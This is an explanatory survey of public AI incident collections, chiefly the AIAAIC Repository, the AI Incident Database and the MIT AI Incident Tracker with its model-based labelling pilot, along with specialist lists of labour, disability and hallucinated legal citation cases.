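# AI incident collections: the AIAAIC Repository, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and specialist lists

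## What AI incident lists record, and how the AIAAIC Repository works

AI incident lists are public collections of events in which an AI system harmed someone, nearly did so, or set off a public dispute. Volunteers, researchers and one intergovernmental body compile the main ones, mostly from news stories. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators study failures so that other crews do not repeat them. Improvements that followed recorded incidents have cut aviation deaths eightyfold since 1970, according to *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced the AI Incident Database. AI has nothing like aviation's reporting system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the few legal duties to report AI incidents, in the EU, California and (from 2027) New York, do not require anyone to publish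 the reports.

A report is one article or document. An incident is the event behind it, in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. Three newspaper articles about the same wrongful arrest are three reports of one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. AIAAIC uses "controversy" for public dispute or concern about a system, and may list one even if no specific harmful event took place.

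The AI Incident Database (AIID) has been public since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, which human editors accept or reject under a set of rules that grows as new cases come up. The editors then group accepted reports into incidents. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The OECD runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) as an evidence base for policymakers. AIM uses a language model to classify news events as incidents or hazards. Mengesha and colleagues report 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID.

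### From private project to public repository

Like the AIID, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository relies on people, but it admits a wider range of events. Charlie Pownall, its founder and managing editor, started it in June 2019 as a private, professional project to understand the reputational risks of AI. According to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the repository later became an open resource, independent of government and industry, and is used by researchers, teachers, journalists, NGOs and policymakers.

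The repository's starting point probably explains much of what it contains. A controversy can badly damage a company's reputation even when nobody was hurt, so someone tracking reputational risk has good reason to record it.

### How an entry gets in

Anyone can propose an entry through AIAAIC's online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. Submitters must give their real name and an email address, then describe what happened, when it happened or escalated, where it began and where it spread. They must also name the organisations that developed or used the system, though naming the system itself is optional. The form also requires them to identify the issue at stake, such as privacy or misinformation, and describe the "actual or potential" impact, so they can report cases where the damage has not happened yet. They must support the submission with links to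 trustworthy news, research, audits or investigations.

AIAAIC then reviews the submission against the criteria in its user guide. It says it is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm and cases in which real or perceived secrecy about a system or its governance contributed to the backlash. People make the decision, whether an item starts with an outsider's submission or a news story. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) still describes the repository as manually curated.

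AIAAIC gives each accepted case a number (AIAAIC1449, for example) and a headline. It publishes the case both as a row in a public Google Sheet, which users can copy and filter, and as a page on its website. The page can draw on several reports. By AIAAIC's estimate, the repository's roughly 1,500 cases in 2024 were based on more than 10,000 media, research, legal and other documents, or about six or seven per case.

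For *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted one incident to AIAAIC and one to the AIID, then compared the two databases. They found similar procedures: both databases take voluntary submissions from anyone, offer no incentive to report, and review submissions before publishing them. One difference is that the AIID names its submitters, while AIAAIC keeps them confidential. The AIID's list of submitters credits AIAAIC with 25 incidents.

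### What each entry records

The two databases diverge more in their data fields. Agarwal and Nene found only six in common.

| Fields in both | Only in AIAAIC | Only in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| ID number; headline; description; date of occurrence; deployer; developer | Type of entry; year of release; country; sector; system name; technology; purpose; media trigger; issue; transparency; external harms; internal harms | Parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed |

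AIAAIC's extra fields make it easier to sort by setting than the AIID. Of the 905 AIAAIC entries that Agarwal and Nene analysed, 193 concerned media, entertainment, sport or the arts, 86 the car industry and 75 politics. The AIID's basic fields don't allow that breakdown, but they include one that AIAAIC lacks, for who was hurt, such as patients or members of a minority group. Agarwal and Nene also found it hard to judge an incident's severity from either database. Their comparison slightly understates what the AIID offers, because it also has optional sets of labels, including one that separates realised from potential harm.

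According to the front page of the AIAAIC spreadsheet in July 2024, only Premium members had access to "impact data" and collections on particular topics. Agarwal and Nene had met the same restriction on harm data that spring. A researcher with the free sheet could therefore count entries by sector, country or issue, but not by the harm done. The front page gave no price for membership. It is unclear whether the restriction still applies in late 2026.

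### What the wider scope lets in

AIAAIC's scope is broader than the AIID's in two ways. First, it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a simple scoring formula can qualify whether or not it counts as AI.

The lists also differ in what must have happened for an event to count as an incident. The AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", so the event must be public but need not cause injury. AIAAIC also records controversies.

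One AIAAIC entry shows the difference. South Korea planned to introduce AI-powered digital textbooks that would personalise lessons. More than 56,000 parents opposed the plan, worried about over-reliance and effects on children's development, and their opposition delayed it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of AIAAIC entries, attributes the case to public distrust of AI. Because the parents objected to what the textbooks might do, an AIID editor looking for an alleged harm or near harm might well find neither. The AIID could instead record the case as an "issue", its separate category for potential or anticipated harms.

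The boundary is applied less strictly in practice than it is written. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page featured Incident 1697, about a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The harm is clear, but it came from a person abusing a surveillance tool, and a stricter editor could have left the incident out.

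Agarwal and Nene examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and questioned whether three of them were AI incidents. Two covered Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its Firefly model and OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train GPT-4. Whether those count as AI incidents depends on the definition. The third, AIAAIC1395, records that scientific journals had published papers with AI-generated introductions. The OECD's definition requires harm or an infringement of human rights, and Agarwal and Nene argue that this entry doesn't meet it because the fault lay with the authors' ethics and the journals' screening.

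This looks more like AIAAIC applying its own, broader rule, which allows entries about disputes over training data, than the inconsistency they describe. But it does mean that the number of entries in the repository is not a count of harms.

### How many entries there are

The size of the AIAAIC Repository is hard to establish. Published figures range from over 850 in 2022 to "over 2,000" in 2026, and they do not rise steadily in between. An undated beSpacific post, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, quotes AIAAIC's description of "1,000+ incidents and controversies". Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents on 5 May 2024. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Pownall co-wrote, gave more than 1,500 "incidents and issues".

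The 905 is the odd one out. Agarwal and Nene's own sample includes entry AIAAIC1449, so the numbering had already passed 1,400. Perhaps they counted only the rows that AIAAIC had typed as incidents and left out issues and controversies; perhaps deletions had left gaps in the numbering. They do not explain the difference, and its cause remains unknown. Other evidence favours the higher figure. In September 2024 the researchers behind *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* downloaded 622 entries with occurrence dates in 2023 and 2024 alone. Adding those to the 850 or so from 2022 gives roughly 1,470, close to the total in the taxonomy paper and nowhere near 905. (The sum is rough, since AIAAIC can add an old event late.)

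The two figures from 2026 come from a single paper by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 1,478 AIAAIC entries, each represented by one media article, but the repository may be a different size from this working dataset. The paper also states that AIAAIC's harms taxonomy drew on over 2,000 incidents. The taxonomy's creators put the number at 1,500, so the larger number cannot describe what they had in 2024. It may be a later total for the whole repository, though the paper gives no source for it. "Over 2,000" is the latest published figure, but it is uncertain and probably includes controversies.

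### The harms taxonomy

By 2023 AIAAIC's categories no longer fit its entries well, partly because generative AI had brought new kinds of harm. That June it issued an open call, and more than 25 volunteers from several countries and professions joined a working group to write a new taxonomy (a fixed set of labels). Abercrombie and colleagues published a first version in 2024.

The group began by surveying about 50 users of the repository by email. It read the existing taxonomies and several human rights charters, wrote a draft, and sent it to outside experts. Members then tested the draft in nine rounds between February and April 2024, labelling 39 AIAAIC incidents and producing more than 1,000 annotations. After each round they looked for disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly.

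The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms:

- **Autonomy:** loss of control over one's decisions, identity or work, including impersonation and copyright loss.
- **Physical:** injury, death or damage to property.
- **Psychological:** addiction, harassment and trauma, among others.
- **Reputational:** defamation, or loss of trust in a person or organisation.
- **Financial and business:** lost earnings, leaked secrets, monopolisation.
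- **Human rights and civil liberties:** discrimination, loss of privacy, loss of due process.
- **Societal and cultural:** job losses, plagiarism, the spread of false information.
- **Political and economic:** manipulation of political beliefs, damage to institutions.
- **Environmental:** direct or indirect damage to the environment.

An annotator can attach as many harms to an incident as the evidence supports, and marks each one "actual" or "potential". A harm is actual if public sources state outright that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. AIAAIC relies on these sources for the label and does not have to establish independently that the harm occurred.

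The paper compares this taxonomy with eight others and shows it as the only one to cover all nine types, which is unsurprising because the types are its own. The paper explains the agreement statistic but reports no scores. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tried the labels at publication, and they doubt whether volunteers can keep up such labour-intensive work.

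In a later opinion piece, *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) criticise other people's taxonomies for a more basic confusion between harm, which has already occurred, and risk, which lies in the future. They say industry and academia regularly mix the two, citing a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm and a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that does the same with "security breaches". A missing fail-safe, they reason, may lead to damage but is not itself damage. They also complain that the International AI Safety Report described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. They suspect that some of the confusion is convenient, because a company that talks about speculative risks can avoid talking about the people its products have already hurt.

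The distinction is sound and useful for reading any incident list, and the Microsoft example illustrates it well. But AIAAIC's taxonomy does not follow it strictly. It counts "over-reliance" as a psychological harm, under a definition that includes "actual or potential negative impacts". It also counts a perceived breach of ethics or social norms as a societal harm. An annotator using these labels could probably find a harm in the journal introductions of AIAAIC1395, and perhaps in the Korean textbooks. The "actual" and "potential" marks help only if people using the data distinguish between them.

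### What 202 entries on privacy and ethics showed

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* illustrates how researchers can use the repository. From the 622 entries for 2023 and 2024, the researchers took the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. They removed duplicates, added new entries each week until 1 November 2024, and screened out those that described a system without any verified harm, risk or public concern. That left 202 entries, which two researchers coded independently, settling disagreements in weekly meetings.

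The researchers attributed 117 incidents (58%) to organisational causes, such as failing to get consent or breaking the law. They attributed 69 (34%) to human causes, chiefly deliberate misuse, and 25 (12%) to technical causes such as errors and bias. An incident could have several causes. The most common type of incident was fake content, including impersonation and non-consensual imagery. Seven cases combined such imagery with harassment, and all seven targeted children.

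News of these incidents came most often from victims and the general public. The study criticises developers and the organisations that use their systems for disclosing so little, and acknowledges that its data would tend to miss whatever those organisations do not disclose.

AIAAIC lists both incidents and controversies, and even after a second screening, only 90 of the 202 cases (45%) recorded concrete harm. Admonishment, mostly public backlash or concern, appeared in 111 (55%). The backlash figure is partly due to the selection, since the researchers kept only cases that were under official investigation or had raised significant public concern.

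The study's main weakness is its reliance on AIAAIC's labels. The researchers read 20 random entries without the privacy or ethics label and found that 12 fitted the study's definitions anyway. If that rate held for the roughly 410 entries they had set aside, they left out about 250 relevant cases, more than they analysed. Twenty is a small sample, so the true number could be quite different. The researchers answer that the extra cases showed the same patterns as the ones they already had. That is a fair defence of their taxonomy, which needs examples of every kind of incident (though the paper gives the number of kinds as 13 in one place and 14 in another). It is a much weaker defence of the percentages, which describe only the entries that carried the right label.

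## How the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies another database's incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID rather than collecting its own. After the AIID's editors have accepted and grouped the reports, a language model labels each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. In November 2026 the tracker's front page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, gave a total of 1,600 incidents. This round figure is probably a little behind the AIID, whose numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

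The tracker therefore has the same gaps as the AIID. It adds a full set of labels. A model can redo these for the whole database whenever the categories change, which AIAAIC's volunteers could hardly do by hand.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maintains the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is easy to confuse with the tracker. The tracker lists reported events, whereas the repository catalogues risks described in other people's work, including some that may never have happened. Its first edition listed 777 risks from 43 published documents. The repository's team wrote two taxonomies to sort its risks, and the tracker reuses both to sort incidents.

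### From news reports to labels

Simon Mylius developed the tool while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Arcola AI now builds and runs the pipeline that turns reports into labels. In April 2025 the tool called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident, according to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025).

In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms they described, and assigned the cause and risk categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led it to misclassify some incidents. The tool stored a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating for every incident, so that people could trace mistakes.

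The labels fall into five groups.

| Label | What the model decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who or what mainly caused the harm (entity), whether it was an expected result of pursuing some goal (intent), and when it arose (timing) | Human, AI or other; intentional, unintentional or other; pre-deployment, post-deployment or other |
| Domain | The broad type of risk | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; AI system safety, failures and limitations |
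| Subdomain | The narrower type of risk | 24 options, such as "overreliance and unsafe use" |
| EU AI Act risk level | Where the system would fall under the EU's AI law | Unacceptable (banned), high (regulated), limited (transparency duties), minimal (unregulated) |
| Severity | How bad each kind of harm was | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |

The AI Incident Database still describes the taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, but later slides from the MIT AI Risk Repository include a 24th, multi-agent risks.

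The severity scale began with ten kinds of harm, adapted from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They are injury or death, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasion of privacy. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Mylius does not treat the same severity level as equally bad across categories, so a "severe" privacy harm is not equivalent to a "severe" injury.

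In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) changed its scale from 0–10 to 1–5 and revised its definitions to make them less ambiguous. It also relabelled every incident so that old and new entries would be comparable, and added an assessment of each incident's effect on national security.

### One incident, labelled

In early 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after joining a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* that the company was the British engineering firm Arup.

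The AIID records this as Incident 634, with 25 reports. Its entry, *Alleged Deepfake CFO Scam Reportedly Costs Multinational Engineering Firm Arup $25 Million*, displays the machine-made MIT labels:

- Entity: human
- Intent: intentional
- Timing: post-deployment
- Domain: malicious actors and misuse
- Subdomain: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation

These labels all look right. The software did what its users wanted, so the cause is human and intentional even though the deception depended on AI. The 25 reports include general articles about deepfake scams and bank fraud, so a model reading all of them has to identify which harms came from the Arup incident.

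The AIID entry does not show the other two labels, severity and EU level. A reviewer would judge severity mainly by financial loss, since the sum is known. The EU level is harder to assign. The AI Act imposes transparency duties on deepfakes, which points to "limited" risk, but it also bans some systems that use deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, so a reviewer could argue for "unacceptable". This is difficult partly because the Act mostly sorts systems by their intended use, while incidents often involve uses the developer never intended.

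### What the labels show

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents are labeled "intentional" and only 2% "pre-deployment". The largest domain is "malicious actors", followed by "system safety, failures and limitations". Deepfake video generation is the most common primary purpose of the systems involved.

The 2% figure is weak evidence of where AI failures originate. Most AIID reports come from the news, and journalists rarely hear about a system that failed before anyone used it. A flaw in the training data can also go unnoticed until the system is in use, and the resulting incident will probably count as post-deployment.

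The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the shares labelled intentional and human-caused. The share that the model attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. In an older version of the results, *Risk Classification Overview*, 329 of the 426 incidents in the malicious-actors domain were in the fraud subdomain.

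"Fraud" is a slightly misleading name for that subdomain, which covers any use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others. Its examples include plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery, so a student submitting an AI-written essay and a teenager making fake nudes of a classmate could both be classified there, alongside the Arup fraud. The trend is therefore broader than a rise in financial crime. It is also a trend in shares of reported incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even the raw counts reflect changes in reporting and in the use of AI, as well as changes in how often AI does harm.

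Some of the rise in intentional incidents may come from relabelling. The AIID still displays counts from an earlier run, in which the model labelled 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional. *Risk Classification Overview* put the share at 51% of roughly 1,200 incidents. If the old labels had stayed the same, about 200 of the roughly 230 new incidents would have had to be intentional. That proportion is possible but high, so the model probably labelled some of the older incidents differently in the later run.

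Other categories are almost empty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* chart of subdomains showed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, and its *Harm Severity* chart showed only one incident with more than negligible environmental damage. The severity scale rates individual events, so it cannot capture harms that build up across many of them, such as job losses, and a near-empty category is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare.

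### The June 2026 pilot

All of this depends on whether the model labels incidents sensibly. In April 2025, Mylius reported that early spot-checks suggested the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. Those ratings used the old 0–10 scale, on which a point was a smaller difference in severity than it is now. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful test.

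The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and labelled the incidents independently, using the same instructions as the model and no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of labels. The team compared these with the labels from eight models. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude: Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using), Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The others were Kimi K2.5, GPT 5.2 and two Google models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

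For cause, domain and subdomain, the team counted how often two raters chose the same category. Severity and EU risk level have an order, so a near miss should count for more than a wild one. For these the team also used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(wᵢⱼ · Oᵢⱼ) / Σ(wᵢⱼ · Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of levels. O is the share of incidents that one rater put at level i and the other at level j, and E is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two levels, so a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance.

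Suppose three people rate four invented incidents on a four-level scale:

| Incident | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With only four incidents, a single rating can change kappa greatly. Ben and Cal each match Ana on three of the four. Ben's one miss is by a single level, so the average squared gap between his ratings and Ana's is 0.25. The average expected by chance, found by pairing each of Ana's ratings with each of Ben's, is 3. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92. Cal's one miss is by three levels, so his average squared gap is 2.25, against 2.5 expected by chance, and his kappa is only 0.10.

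The two reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 on severity ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on EU risk level ("moderate"). The team attributes the disagreement to incomplete reports, categories that call for judgement, and differences in the reviewers' experience. The severity score may also be low because most incidents cause only one or two of the ten kinds of harm. If both reviewers rate nearly all the other kinds "negligible", the agreement expected by chance is high, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

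With the original instructions, several models met or beat the human figure on severity, domain and cause. The models that fell short on subdomain did so by about one incident. The clear failure was EU risk level, where Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative scores, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Across all models and prompts tested, 57% of the errors put the risk too low and 43% too high, which suggests confusion about the definitions more than a consistent bias in one direction.

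The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure its consistency. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was among the models that agreed best with people on severity, so high agreement on one label doesn't guarantee consistency between runs.

To fix the EU labels, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models had disagreed with the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies.

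This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to show much. If a model matches the consensus on seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Severity has 100 ratings, but they still come from only ten incidents. The team acknowledges the problem and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

A bigger concern is that the team wrote the revised instructions to correct errors on these ten incidents, then measured the improvement on the same ten. Some of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to this sample, so it might be smaller on new incidents.

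The human baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds. It compares the two reviewers' first attempts with each other, whereas each model was compared with the consensus the reviewers reached after discussion. That consensus should contain fewer mistakes than either first attempt, so a model that made as many mistakes as a reviewer could still score above the baseline. On severity, matching the human baseline is a modest standard because that baseline was only 0.31.

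The team plans a study with more incidents and intends to set aside some human-reviewed ones to check how the pipeline performs over time. It also suggests using more reviewers per incident. It said it would relabel the full AIID with the updated model and instructions.

### What has changed since

The larger study had not appeared by November 2026. The tracker's front page still said that no systematic validation was complete, while its chart pages said that an article was forthcoming and that the tracker's classifications agreed with expert consensus about as well as two experts agreed with each other. The pilot is still the only public evidence for that level of agreement.

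The relabelling may well have happened. *Risk Classification Overview* put 3% of incidents at the EU's "unacceptable" level and 35% at "high", while the later version gives 5% and 26%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not explained the change, but the incident counts help narrow down the causes. The older page implies a total of about 1,200 incidents, with about 425 at "high". If the later percentages cover all 1,600 incidents, about 415 were at "high". In that case, the number at "high" stayed about the same or fell slightly while the database grew by nearly 400 incidents.

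For new incidents alone to explain that, almost none of them could have been high-risk, which is implausible. The model must have moved some older incidents out of the category. Newer cases may account for part of the rise at the "unacceptable" level, which had reached 4% of 2025's incidents in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*.

The most likely cause is the planned relabelling with clearer EU instructions. The severity scale now covers thirteen kinds of harm, up from ten in the pilot, which also suggests that the incidents have been reclassified since then. Whatever the reason, the nine-point drop in the share of "high-risk" incidents does not mean that AI systems became safer. Anyone quoting these percentages should give the date of the version they used.

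### Who uses the results, and who gets the credit

In March, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2026) released its World Disasters Report, which includes a chart from the tracker. The chart's source line correctly names the AIID as the underlying database, but its caption says the chart shows how the severity of incidents has changed. The chart actually shows the number of incidents each year in each risk domain. A reader who trusted the caption could easily mistake a rise in the number of incidents for a rise in their severity.

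*Time* handled the data more carefully. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, credits the AIID with compiling the incidents and describes the MIT tool as a way of sorting them that its makers had not yet fully validated. Using the tool's labels, he reports that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. He also quotes Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, who says part of the overall rise reflects closer media attention.

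Other press coverage has credited MIT with the AIID itself. One technology news story about the launch of the Risk Repository described the AIID as the repository's own compilation and said the database held at least 3,000 real-world cases. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation, created and maintains the AIID. The 3,000 was probably a count of reports, since Paeth, Atherton and colleagues put the database at just over 750 incidents around that time. The mix-up can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because an article that cites both the AIID and the MIT tracker is citing the same incidents twice.

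## Lists limited to one sector or one kind of harm

The MIT tracker's labels are too broad to help much with narrower questions, such as how AI harms warehouse staff or wheelchair users. Two research teams used the general collections to study questions like these, and both had to do a lot of searching and sorting to find a fairly small set of cases.

### Searching the general collections

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD AIM and the AIID for harms to workers. AIM was easier to search because its software tags the groups that each incident affects, including "workers". For the United States between January 2023 and 1 August 2024, the tag returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

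The tag is loose and covers both people whose jobs AI changes and people who build AI, such as engineers working under pressure. AIM classed 35% of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25% of its incidents overall, so a good part of the 600 is argument about what AI might do to jobs. In arts, entertainment and recreation, 70% were future threats. Ledford suspects that the news overrepresents entertainment because it gave heavy coverage to the Hollywood strikes, in which performers and writers demanded limits on AI.

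The AIID had no tag for workers. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, searched their 3,545 reports for seven terms, and found matches in 126 incidents. After reading the matching reports, Ledford kept 57 incidents in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work.

A search term's precision is the share of the incidents it found that were about labour, and its recall is the share of all labour incidents that it found. The percentages below are calculated from Ledford's counts.

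| Search term | Incidents found | About labour | Precision | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
| Firing | 19 | 11 | 58% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% | 7% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% | 14% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |

No single search term found even half of the 57 labour incidents. "Scheduling" had perfect precision because it matched only incidents about software that sets workers' shifts, but it missed 51 of the 57. "Compensation" found nearly twice as many labour incidents, but it also returned many consumer settlements and stories about AI companies' internal affairs.

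True recall is probably lower than the last column suggests. Ledford read only the incidents that matched at least one of the seven terms, so the 57 would not include an injury whose report used none of them. AIM's total of 600 comes from an automatic tag and includes future threats, while Ledford checked the AIID's 57 by hand and left out harms that had not happened, so the difference between the totals does not show that AIM has better coverage of work than the AIID.

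*AI for All* (2024), a study of diversity and inclusion, also sorted more than 1,100 entries from the AIID and AIAAIC by hand. It needed a separate category, "more information required", for entries that could not be classified either way.

Incidents that harmed disabled people are even harder to find. In *Toward a taxonomy of negative outcomes from the use of AI-driven systems*, Venkatasubramanian, Hardie and Ranalli (2025) searched eight databases, including the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They found 79 such incidents among more than 17,700 entries, or fewer than one in 200. This fraction is not a rate of harm, because several databases can list the same event and a keyword search misses any report that doesn't mention the victim's disability.

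In 37 of the 79 incidents, a system denied people something vital, such as care funded by Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In another 14, it falsely accused them of something serious. Exam-monitoring software, for example, flagged autistic students' repetitive movements as cheating. In one incident, a resident with dementia died after a fall in a care home that was short of staff because of AI scheduling. That case matters to researchers of both disability and working conditions, but either group could find it only if the report contained the right word.

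Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also found that nobody changed the system after 22 incidents and that the outcome was unclear in 20 more. The unclear cases show a weakness of general lists, which are better at recording an incident than what happened after it.

*Toward a Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (2025) found 175 instances of harm in 76 research papers. An "instance" in a paper is not the same as an incident in a database, so the counts can't be compared directly. But researchers can document a harm by interviewing or observing disabled people, even if no journalist hears of it.

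There is also a practical case for specialist lists. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of them in similar ways even if it rarely fails. Editors of a general list cannot easily give each case its own entry. An editor who covers only one kind of failure can at least try to do so, and can apply expert knowledge to the cases.

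### Court decisions about invented citations

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make up plausible falsehoods, which lawyers have repeatedly submitted to courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these cases in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

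For a case to be listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a court or tribunal must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, but he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. He calls this "a judgment call on my part".

The database grew from 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

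*Mata v. Avianca* is probably its best-known case. Lawyers for a client suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal case law. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

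Charlotin's database has one row for this case, which lists the court, the date, the party at fault ("lawyer"), the tool, the number of errors of each type and the fine, followed by a summary of the judge's reasoning. Readers can check the row against the judgment.

In most entries, the use of AI is less certain. Of 50 consecutive Charlotin entries for decisions from November 2025, only four name a product. Eight list the tool as "unidentified" and 38 list it as "implied", which suggests that somebody inferred AI use from the errors. One of the 38 is *Warfield v. Morehouse*, a Tennessee case in which the defendant complained of nonexistent citations. The court noted the complaint, imposed no sanction and dismissed the case on other grounds. It is easy to check whether a cited case exists, but often harder to tell whether a machine invented it, and people misquoted and garbled citations long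 before ChatGPT.

Matthew Lee, a barrister in London, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom but has a looser rule for inclusion, accepting confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. The list had reached 100 entries by 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He warns that an entry is not proof that anyone used AI, and that 100 entries may not mean 100 separate judgments. By his provisional count, 64% of entries involve people or companies without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers.

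A decision made the day after Lee's announcement shows why the rule matters. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England chose to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done at age 11. Her written record relied on *R v J*, a case that does not exist. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record only on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered the error. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the mistake did not affect the outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. The CPS had relied on a fictitious case before, as Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

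The case clearly fits Lee's list, which had grown to 101 entries by 5 November. It fits Charlotin's list only if the judges implied that AI was to blame. The false citation went unnoticed for more than five months, and might never have been found if the boy's lawyers had not challenged the prosecution.

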